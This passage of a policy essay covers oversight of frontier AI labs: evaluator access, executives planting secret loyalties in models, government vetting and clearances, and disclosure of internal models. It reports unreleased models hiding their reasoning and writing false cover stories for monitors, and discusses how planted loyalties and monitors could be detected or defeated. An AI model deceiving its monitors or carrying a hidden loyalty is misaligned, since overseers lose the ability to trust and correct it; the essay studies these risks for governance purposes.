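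Technology can protect the evaluators' secrets as well. A lab that knows the test questions could train its model to pass. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Inspectors investigating executives would also need to keep their requests secret, so that nobody could alter a log before they asked for it.

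### Looking at the model or at its owner

OpenAI has asked Apollo to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that helped the chief executive blackmail a senator might pass all of Apollo's tests, because it would be doing what its developer wants if the chief executive counts as the developer. METR's task at OpenAI covers one training run, and Transluce's covers the tests themselves, so neither would have reason to open an executive's usage log.

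These evaluators have a better chance of finding a secret loyalty. Apollo will examine training data, records of interventions during training, and whether training rewarded subversion. A loyalty to one person would probably count as subversion of everyone else at the company. Goodfire will examine the internals of models as they train. The auditing experiment suggests that people with this kind of access can sometimes find a planted objective, but they would have to examine the right model, and OpenAI selects the models for Apollo.

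METR's agreement with Anthropic covers risks, incidents and safety practices, which is broad enough to include misuse by executives if METR chooses to look for it. It is less clear whether METR could detect such misuse, because its tools resemble those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and such teams don't necessarily see what the chief executive asks the model. METR's staff are also mostly experts on what models can do. A former prosecutor or forensic accountant would know less about training runs but might be quicker to question gaps in the records, such as an account with no entries for a month.

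A lab that wanted its evaluators to catch this kind of abuse would have to include that task in their agreement. The evaluators would need the list of accounts exempt from any rule, the code that enforces the rules, and the right to draw their own random sample of senior staff's requests. They would also need a way to report findings outside the chief executive's office, such as to the independent directors. Government agencies test some models under their own agreements, but those tests also examine the models.

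Staff would still be the most likely source of a tip, because an evaluator with a thousand requests to read may not recognise the name of an obscure senator's aide, while the engineer who handled the account might. That engineer needs to be able to talk to the evaluators without asking anyone first. Anthropic says it would encourage the conversation. At OpenAI, Apollo would have to tell the company about the conversation unless the engineer were on the approved list.

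## Government help with security and the control that comes with it

Anthropic can decline to renew METR's agreement, but no lab can end its relationship with the government of the country where it works. A government can demand records that an evaluator like METR can only request. It can also protect a lab from foreign spies in ways that no company can. In return, officials gain power over the lab's staff and buildings, and eventually over its models.

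### Whether a company can stop a state alone

Even a lab that can afford shielded rooms and excellent engineers needs a government to read a foreign intelligence service's messages, arrest its agents or threaten the state that sent them. When OpenAI's staff found a recorder in their conference room, they needed the FBI to arrest the suspect.

Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle attacks by states. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research told them what AI security needs most. The top-ranked need was a national deterrence strategy, meaning a clear government policy to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Only a government can do this, because deterrence requires sanctions or some other credible retaliation. Better sharing of warnings and incident reports ranked second. Gekker and colleagues also want governments to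 give labs classified intelligence about threats and to pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. A lab defending against the attacker SL5 is meant to stop, a state with a billion dollars to spend, would want all of this help.

Some of the paper's twelve authors have a financial interest in its advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to labs and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. They disclose that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop, and that several recommendations, including public-private partnerships and more auditing, could expand its market. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave its reviewers this disclosure and asked them whether the method could have favoured these interests. The conflict matters more for the advice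 on audits than for the claim that labs need the state, because Irregular sells audits but not deterrence.

Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious in their SL5 draft. They call their five staff levels the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances, but leave open whether this is enough. They suggest that if it isn't, labs might need classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Belfield similarly wrote that companies may eventually need help from intelligence agencies, especially at the top of SL4 and at SL5.

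The government can vet staff more thoroughly than a company can. A company can ask an applicant about her foreign contacts and call her references. The government can also compare her answers with intelligence files and border records, and prosecute her if she lies on its form. If a foreign service recruited her at university, the company would probably never find out, while the FBI might already know. Without government help, a company therefore seems unlikely to stop a determined state from recruiting its staff, although it could build most of SL5's technical defences itself. Government help may fail too, since hackers have stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the government.

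### From a warning to a state project

| Help from the government | Security gained | What officials can then refuse, revoke or order |
|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | The lab learns which suppliers or employees a foreign service is targeting | They can withhold warnings from a lab they dislike |
| Vetting of staff | Checks against records that only the state has | They can refuse or revoke a person's clearance, which may end that person's job |
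| Accredited sites | Outside experts look for bugs and leaking radio signals | They can withdraw accreditation and stop work in the building |
| Classification | Leakers risk prison, and officials control who gets access | They can forbid publication, exclude foreigners and keep evidence out of court |
| A single state-run project | One organisation to defend, with the state's full resources | They can decide what the model is for, who uses it and who runs the project |

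A lab can accept warnings without giving up much. If officials stop sending them, it is about as safe as it was before.

Vetting creates more dependence. To get clearances, an American company normally needs an agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires classified information. The help therefore tends to come with a contract, and the government becomes a customer that can cancel it. The June 2026 presidential memorandum, which offered labs help with vetting, may provide another route.

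Government accreditation would fix a weakness in the SL5 draft, which lets a lab's own security chief certify its buildings. Vetting could also cover the chief executive, whom the draft barely restrains, because the most senior manager of a cleared American company must hold a security clearance. Both steps would make it harder for executives to misuse a model, but they would also make it easier for officials to pressure those executives.

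A lab whose staff have clearances and whose buildings are accredited meets most of the conditions for classified work. It doesn't have to take on such work, but an official who wanted to classify its research would face fewer practical objections.

### How officials can use a clearance

The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953, four years after he had advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The board that heard his case the next spring had FBI files that his lawyers could not see, and it sent them out of the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The board found him loyal, but two of its three members voted against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

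The commission then ruled against Oppenheimer by four votes to one. The majority cited his character and communist associations and said that his opinion of the bomb was not the reason. The case against him had some substance, because he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. But his consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the ruling protected few secrets. It did end his influence on policy. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because of its flawed process.

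*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) shows how little courts will usually do for someone who is refused a security clearance. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy refused him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal was justified. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that deciding whether to grant one means predicting how someone will behave, which outsiders are poorly placed to review. In another case that year, the court left some room for employees to argue that a security dismissal violated the Constitution.

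A president can also put pressure on an employer by suspending its employees' security clearances. In April 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The memorandum also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so the suspension did little harm to its business. An AI lab whose researchers all needed clearances would have had to choose between keeping the employee and continuing its research.

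Officials who vet employees also make many honest mistakes, and these can hide dishonest decisions. Suppose officials vet a lab's 1,000 employees and wrongly refuse 3% of them, or 30 people. If they also refuse five engineers for complaining about how an agency uses the model, the lab will see 35 refusals. If the reasons are secret, it can't tell which five were political. The lab can reduce this danger by asking for government vetting only where it needs it. If only the 40 custodians of the weights need government clearance and the lab checks everyone else itself, officials could remove 40 people instead of 1,000.

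### What classification would change

American officials can't ordinarily classify a private company's discoveries. The general classification rules cover information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they wouldn't cover a lab's own training methods unless the lab developed them under a government contract. The main exception is atomic weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also covers private discoveries. Congress could pass a similar law for AI.

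Such a law would greatly restrict publication. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information. People who have worked with secrets face tighter limits. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from it.

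If a lab's research became classified, METR's evaluators would need clearances and would probably have to submit their reports to officials. That would end most of the editorial freedom METR has under its agreement with Anthropic. An engineer who told a reporter about a misused model might go to prison, while today she mainly risks losing her job and being sued.

The lab would also lose many of its foreign researchers, since the government normally grants clearances only to citizens. This would make it harder for some foreign services to place an agent, although Americans have also spied for other countries. It would also slow research, and some of the excluded scientists would presumably go to work for competitors abroad.

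Secrecy can also keep evidence out of court. After a B-29 bomber crashed in 1948, three widows sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that it contained military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described engine trouble and neglected maintenance, and revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment on board. If a lab's employee sued over a dismissal, officials could similarly say that the lab's usage logs were too sensitive for a judge to see.

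### One project instead of several labs

Forethought thinks that a single centralized project would raise the risk of a coup. If several labs have models of similar quality, the people who control one of them can't easily overpower everyone else. Another lab's model might detect their hacking or find a secret loyalty in their systems, and staff who object can leave for a competitor. A single project removes these obstacles and gives whoever runs it exclusive access to the best models. If the state runs the project, the people in charge may also command soldiers and police.

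Forethought concedes that a single centralized project would be easier to guard than several, and that American labs would no longer cut corners to beat one another. If each of five labs had an independent 20% chance of losing its weights to a foreign state, the chance of at least one theft would be 67%. Even if a single project were twice as likely as each lab to suffer a theft, because every spy would target it, the overall risk would fall to 40%.

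Centralization also leaves fewer people in a position to attempt a coup. Suppose the leaders of each lab have a 2% chance of attempting one in a given year, and rival labs help to defeat nine attempts in ten. With five labs, the yearly risk of a successful coup is about 5 × 2% × 10%, or 1%. If a single project also has a 2% chance of an attempt, but an attempt succeeds 60% of the time, the risk is 1.2%. On these assumptions, centralization increases the risk only if it makes an attempt more than five times as likely to succeed.

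Forethought's argument therefore depends on how much rival labs would hinder a usurper. They would hinder one a great deal if they were close behind and willing to act, but very little if the leading lab was already a year ahead. A state project might also change the chance that someone attempts a takeover. It would be a much bigger prize, which could attract the wrong people, but officials would probably vet its leaders more carefully than anyone vets a founder. Forethought's conclusion seems right for a project that answers to one president, though the arguments are more evenly balanced than they first appear.

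Belfield favours a project that the United States would run with its allies and companies. It would start with a small pilot and gradually take in other frontier work. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or by a big technology company. Allies could help prevent a coup if they held part of the chips or the keys. A promise to consult them would be a much weaker safeguard. In 1946, Congress cut Britain off from American atomic secrets despite a wartime agreement to cooperate. Senator McMahon, who wrote the law, later said he had not known about the agreement.

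### Overseers of secret programmes

A government project would have overseers that private labs lack. Congressional committees could demand documents, an inspector general could investigate complaints from inside the project, and courts could hear challenges. American experience suggests that these checks find serious abuses, but often years late.

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used brutal methods to question them. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee first heard about the methods in September 2002, after the CIA had started using them. The other members learned about them four years later, on the day President George W. Bush revealed the programme to the public. The committee's staff read millions of pages and in 2014 published a highly critical summary, parts of which the CIA disputed. The staff worked on computers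 that the CIA supplied, and the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly gained access to the part reserved for the committee. METR's evaluators risk a similar intrusion because they work on Anthropic's hardware.

Overseers may also know about an abuse and be unable to reveal it. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls, but the programme was classified, so he could not correct Clapper in public. Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked evidence of the programme that June.

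A secret court had repeatedly approved the NSA's collection of people's records after hearing only the government's side. In 2015, an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. The people whose records the NSA held could show they had grounds to sue only after somebody broke secrecy rules.

Inspectors general can be much faster. In August 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress, so the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told Congress that it existed. Congress received the text within about six weeks of the filing. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. In January 2025, he dismissed about 17 other inspectors general without the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

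These cases are still better than the situation at a private lab, where no committee has a standing right to learn what the chief executive does with the model. They also suggest that a secret AI project would need protections from the start, because ten years is far too long to wait for a report on a system that changes every few months.

### Washington's voluntary arrangements

In late 2026, the US government's involvement with AI labs is mostly at the lowest levels. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests new models under voluntary agreements with labs. It signed the first two with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. These agreements give it access to major models before and after their release, but no power to stop a release.

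The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June 2026, the day before OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August, officials met the leading companies to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. The government was keeping its rulebook private, which displeased smaller labs (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). There may be good reasons to hide details of a test for cyber weapons, but a company can't show that officials have applied the rules unfairly if it can't read them.

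On 29 September, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the accord calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on models. The accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force.

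Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which will also deal with consumers, religious groups and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel agency. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027. Clayton said making companies report incidents was a central priority, and the force is considering whether to make reporting mandatory.

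Nothing published so far gives the force the power to command a lab or enforce the accord. But Clayton's office already sets the standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence and helps set the government's rules on clearances. The SL5 draft copies those room standards. If labs moved up the ladder, Clayton, who advises the president on AI policy, would also have a large say in the conditions on which they get security help.

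The Justice Department added a separate task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. Its stated aim is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). An executive who planted a secret loyalty in an AI model would clearly fit that description, but an official might also apply it to an employee who told reporters about that loyalty.

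Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology, also brings a lab owner and officials together behind closed doors. Elon Musk, who owns the frontier lab xAI, co-leads it under Emil Michael, a member of the Super Intelligence Force. Watchdog groups sued, alleging that the panel breaks a law requiring open meetings and balanced membership. On 23 November, a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether the panel is lawful, and no evidence has emerged that anyone has misused it.

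### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over terms of use showed how much pressure the government can apply even to a lab that does not depend on it for security. In February 2026, the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on how the department used Claude. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused because he was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones.

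On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge called the government's record justifying these actions "slim" and ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism.

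Anthropic also challenged the designation in Washington, DC, under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during a conflict, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

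On 25 September, the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had turned down questions from one agency's researchers and that Anthropic considered a possible military operation a breach of its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might stop cooperating during an operation and that people might die as a result. They did not require a bad motive and considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read this law, too, as requiring malicious intent.

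The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has, since 2018, reversed three major decisions that favoured the executive.

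Each side can accuse the other of usurping power. An elected government has good reason not to let a chief executive decide which military operations may go ahead. But a limit on using AI for mass surveillance also protects the public from officials, and Forethought wants models to refuse some orders for this reason. Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can treat that ability to refuse as a security risk. The Pentagon could reasonably have bought from another supplier, but it went much further by trying to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor's unrelated business.

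Anthropic could go to court and keep working because the Pentagon was only a customer. If its researchers had needed Pentagon clearances to enter their own building, the harm from losing them would not have been "contained", and a judge might have refused under *Egan* to consider whether officials were right to withdraw the clearances.

### What contractors may tell Congress

On 20 November, Trump ordered all federal contractors to consult the White House when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch. Contractors must withhold whatever officials consider privileged, and those that refuse could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). They could also lose the chance to win future contracts, according to Higham's *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (2026).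 Democrats take control of both chambers in January and plan many investigations. The White House says it is protecting executive privilege, which presidents of both parties have used to keep their deliberations confidential. The privilege has limits, and claims of it often lead to long legal fights.

The order seems to cover questions from Congress about how an agency uses a lab's model, but not questions about a chief executive's private use of it. A cautious company might consult the White House before answering either kind. The order therefore weakens congressional oversight most where officials and executives might be working together, because the officials would hear of each question before Congress got an answer.

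Congress could attach conditions to security help before labs come to depend on it. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court deferred to the executive on security clearances "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress could let a panel of cleared judges review clearance refusals and revocations at AI labs. During the review, the affected employee would keep their job but stay out of the enclaves that hold model weights. Congress could also require the agency that vets staff to be separate from the agencies that buy models, and let employees take concerns to the congressional intelligence committees without telling the White House or their employer.

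The panel might occasionally restore a real spy's access, and waiting for its decisions would slow some research. But it would have time to read every file, even if it received appeals from all 30 people whom officials wrongly refused in the lab of 1,000.

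## Which information can be public when the weights are secret

In the B-29 case, the Air Force withheld the whole accident report, though it could have given the three widows the pages about the engine and kept back anything about the secret equipment on board. An AI lab can likewise keep its weights secret and still publish what its model can do, and it can show a few independent people the information it can't publish. For each kind of information, the lab has to weigh how much it would help a thief or a rival against how much it would help someone who is checking on the lab and its leaders.

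### Eight kinds of information

| Information | Help to a thief or rival | Help to an overseer | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high; a copy is the model | Medium; auditors can search them for a planted loyalty | Auditors, inside the lab only |
| Algorithms | Very high; they improve every later model | Low to medium; they show what training rewarded | A few auditors |
| Architecture (hard case) | High | High if the design hides the model's reasoning, otherwise low | Auditors see the design; the public learns its effect on safety |
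| Capability scores (hard case) | Low to medium; they show what is possible and who is ahead | High | The public, perhaps after a delay |
| Rules of conduct | Low | High; they set out whom the model should obey | The public |
| Records of who uses the model for what (hard case) | Low for totals, medium for single requests | Very high | Overseers see the logs; the public gets totals |
| Safety arguments (hard case) | Low to medium | High | Several reviewers see everything; the public gets a redacted version |
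| Security details | Very high for a thief | Medium | An outside assessor; the public gets the grade |

These ratings are rough judgements, and a lab would probably dispute some of them. The rules of conduct are the easiest to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing theirs in 2024, when Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* for TIME. Forethought wants such rules to forbid models that do AI research from helping anyone insert a secret loyalty. If the rule is public, outsiders can test whether the model follows it. Internal versions without safeguards may not follow it, so a lab should also publish which of its models are exempt.

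Usage records are the hardest case because they are the best evidence of misuse by leaders but also contain the lab's research. A rival who read a month of engineers' requests would learn which training methods the lab was trying. But an overseer can learn a lot without reading the requests. For example, a lab could publish that 1,200 employees can use its newest model, that three accounts are exempt from logging, and that executives sent the model 4,000 requests last month. None of this would help anyone train a model, and the board could ask why the three accounts are exempt.

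OpenAI recently published the kind of scores that labs usually keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in material it has not seen before. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently. Rivals can use these figures to judge OpenAI's progress without learning its methods. However, outsiders can't easily check the figures because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code.

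A safety argument, or safety case, explains why a lab thinks its model won't cause a catastrophe. It is hard to decide how much of it to publish, because it may describe the lab's safeguards well enough for someone to defeat them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the training that shapes a model's behaviour from the monitors that catch violations. Describing the training seldom exposes a weakness, but describing a monitor can, so most redactions should concern monitors.

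A lab can often report the effect of an architecture without revealing the design. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a proposal from July 2026, gives a reason to publish the design too. At present, each lab has an incentive to research models whose reasoning nobody can read, since a competitor might do it first. If all labs could see one another's work, a lab that did this would make its own model harder to monitor for an advantage its rivals would immediately share, so it might decide against the research. The argument is good, but it depends on every lab publishing.

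### Models that only the staff have seen

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their newest internal models. More than two dozen sources said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than anything on sale and were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

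The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how widespread these views are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The public had already heard about some of these models' successes. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped with hundreds of other proofs. OpenAI had also admitted that its models attacked Hugging Face. But the public learned about the internal debate from employees who were probably risking their jobs. Outsiders still don't know how many such models exist, who is allowed to use them, or for what purposes.

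According to Mills, one option under discussion is to reserve future frontier models for internal use for the sake of safety. The motive may be sincere, and the decision may be right for a really dangerous model, but the same few people would have sole use of the model whatever the motive. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected labs to cut back their releases for competitive reasons, and safety now gives them another reason. The public would also lose direct use of the models, which the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls perhaps the most important form of transparency, since users find out things that they couldn't learn from published scores.

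### What labs must disclose about internal models

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that cover some models used only inside a lab. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU supplements its AI Act with a code of practice for the companies that sign it.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General policy | Published; must cover catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | A high-level description for regulators |
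| Regular reports on internal use | A confidential summary of risk assessments every three months | The same | No fixed schedule; the lab reassesses after material changes |
| Detailed evidence | Not required | Not required | A full report, including how the lab uses the model, once the model is on the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

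Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines these rules as they stood in January 2026, along with a federal bill, and finds that it is often unclear when the rules apply. Both states expect a lab to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The EU's act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which should include internal deployment, though this reading is untested. The act's recitals also suggest that a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. If a court agreed, labs might have to submit the EU's detailed reports for internal models too, although the paper assumes that they don't.

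The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a lab's code, training data and weights. It would also ban deployment without compliance, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not affect a model that stays inside.

Labs also change their internal models more often than they report on them. Kwon and Casper imagine a lab that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but the lab itself decides whether any single change was big enough to disclose. Even when it does disclose a change, the two states receive a summary without the test data behind it. A regulator that can demand more must first know that there is something to ask for. New York makes labs register every two years, so it knows who they are but not which models they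 run. California has no register, though its law protects some whistleblowers and New York's doesn't.

None of these rules is aimed at insider capture. The state reports concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that escapes its developers' oversight. If a chief executive had a model study a senator's finances, that probably wouldn't appear in the reports, even if the lab reported often.

Charnock and colleagues come closer. They want labs to report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They would ask roughly how many employees can use the internal models and how senior those employees are, but this is not among their first four questions. Those cover the bad behaviour a lab watches for, how far its internal models exceed its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training pipeline that a human expert reviews. The last answer would help an auditor who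 suspected a secret loyalty. They could easily add a fifth question about who has access and whose requests are not logged, which an honest lab could answer in an afternoon.

### Who would get what

Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but they agreed on four measures. A lab that reached a major new capability would announce it publicly, without explaining how it did so. Labs would publish the rules they train their models to follow. They would also publish their safety cases, with redactions where necessary, and no regulator would have to approve them. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection.

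Kokotajlo went further in his 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, which argued against developing AGI in secret. He proposed that once a lab's models reached certain scores, it would keep a public leaderboard of its best internal results. The lab would give at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its safety case and keep it up to date, and employees could criticise the safety case on social media without clearing their posts first.

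If each of ten thousand researchers has a 0.1% chance of revealing something, a leak is practically certain. The scheme can still work because the researchers would see only the model's answers. A rival could use those answers for distillation, so the lab would have to limit how much each researcher could ask. If everyone had the same limit and the rival recruited ten of them, it would get a thousandth of the total answers.

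So many testers would also be likely to find a planted loyalty by chance. If each had only a 0.05% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one did would be 99%, compared with 0.3% for a team of six. They would not find a loyalty that only a secret password could trigger, or learn what the executives were asking the model. The executives might also be using a different version from the testers, so an auditor should check that the two versions' fingerprints match.

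Stix and colleagues would have labs tell far fewer people. Their report for Apollo Research had nine authors, including Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI later fired. Under their proposal, a lab would describe a highly advanced model's capabilities, test results and safeguards in a document for selected readers, including cleared staff and the relevant government agencies, before using the model internally. A new board and a new team inside the company would supervise its use of the model. The government could offer energy and better security in return, and a lab worried about foreign spies might well accept. But cleared staff and government agencies are close to being the small circle that Kokotajlo fears. If executives and officials were working together, everyone who received the document might answer to one or the other.

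Forethought's list of recipients for information a lab can't publish protects better against this, because it adds independent auditors and legislators from all the major parties to the employees and officials. Suppose each of these four groups has a 50% chance of keeping quiet about an abuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all four keep quiet is 6%, compared with 25% if only the employees and officials know.

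The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would publish nearly everything, including algorithms and code, but keep secret the weights, much of the training data and a few other details. It assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow AI down and to inspect each other's data centres. Data could leave the research centres at only about 1 MB per second, and all of it would be copied to a public archive. At that speed, a terabyte of weights could still get out in 12 days, so somebody would have to notice the weights in the archive.

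The plan's drafters guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under this arrangement, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure boundary that released only redacted reports, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate. The drafters admit that they are not security experts. If they are roughly right, a lab that lets its researchers go home at night would lose nearly half of its secrets even if it released only redacted reports, and publishing everything would give away another fifth. That is a smaller loss than most labs would expect. But without an international agreement, a lab that published its algorithms would be helping competitors who had promised nothing in return, so algorithms should stay secret for now.

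### Whether announcements spur rivals

A lab that announces a new capability tells its rivals that it is possible and that they are behind. Hiding the method may make this worse, because rivals learn that they have to catch up without any help. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested that a government institute could make the announcement without naming the lab. This might spare the lab some attention, but if there were five leading labs, the other four would still know that a competitor had done it.

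The objection is strongest for information about strategy. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one lab revealed a big shift of computing power towards its own research, other labs would feel they had to do the same. They would have labs share such figures only with regulators, or with outsiders who had signed confidentiality agreements.

The case for secrecy is weaker for capability scores, because labs already announce capabilities when it suits them. After the Riemann proof, Anthropic's rivals knew that it had a remarkable model. A compulsory report would mostly add unflattering results, such as evidence that a model deceives its monitors, and few companies would rush to build a similar model because of those.

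Pachocki conceded that his figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Kokotajlo thanks the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from other labs, so OpenAI informed its competitors without learning about them in return. If every lab had to publish, each would learn about the others. Delaying publication by a few months would further reduce the competitive disadvantage, though the delay would hide more progress as AI research speeds up.

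### What redaction leaves

METR's November reports on Anthropic had to leave out most of their best evidence. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post by someone who had just run a long inquiry into the risk of losing control of AI, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. It would be better for the lab to publish everything on an agreed list unless it could persuade somebody outside the company that a particular passage would help a thief.

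Requiring every lab to answer the same questions, such as how many accounts are exempt from logging, would also help. A refusal to answer would then draw attention, whereas readers are unlikely to notice that the number is missing from a report the lab designs for itself.

A lab can also produce an empty report without redacting anything, by not looking for problems that it would have to disclose. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think labs have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic, since Theranos made many claims on the record, and it took two junior employees, a reporter and a surprise inspection to show that they were false. Somebody has to check what labs report, and labs can evidently permit some checking. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models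 for the first assessment that compared such risks across companies.

### When nobody can act on it

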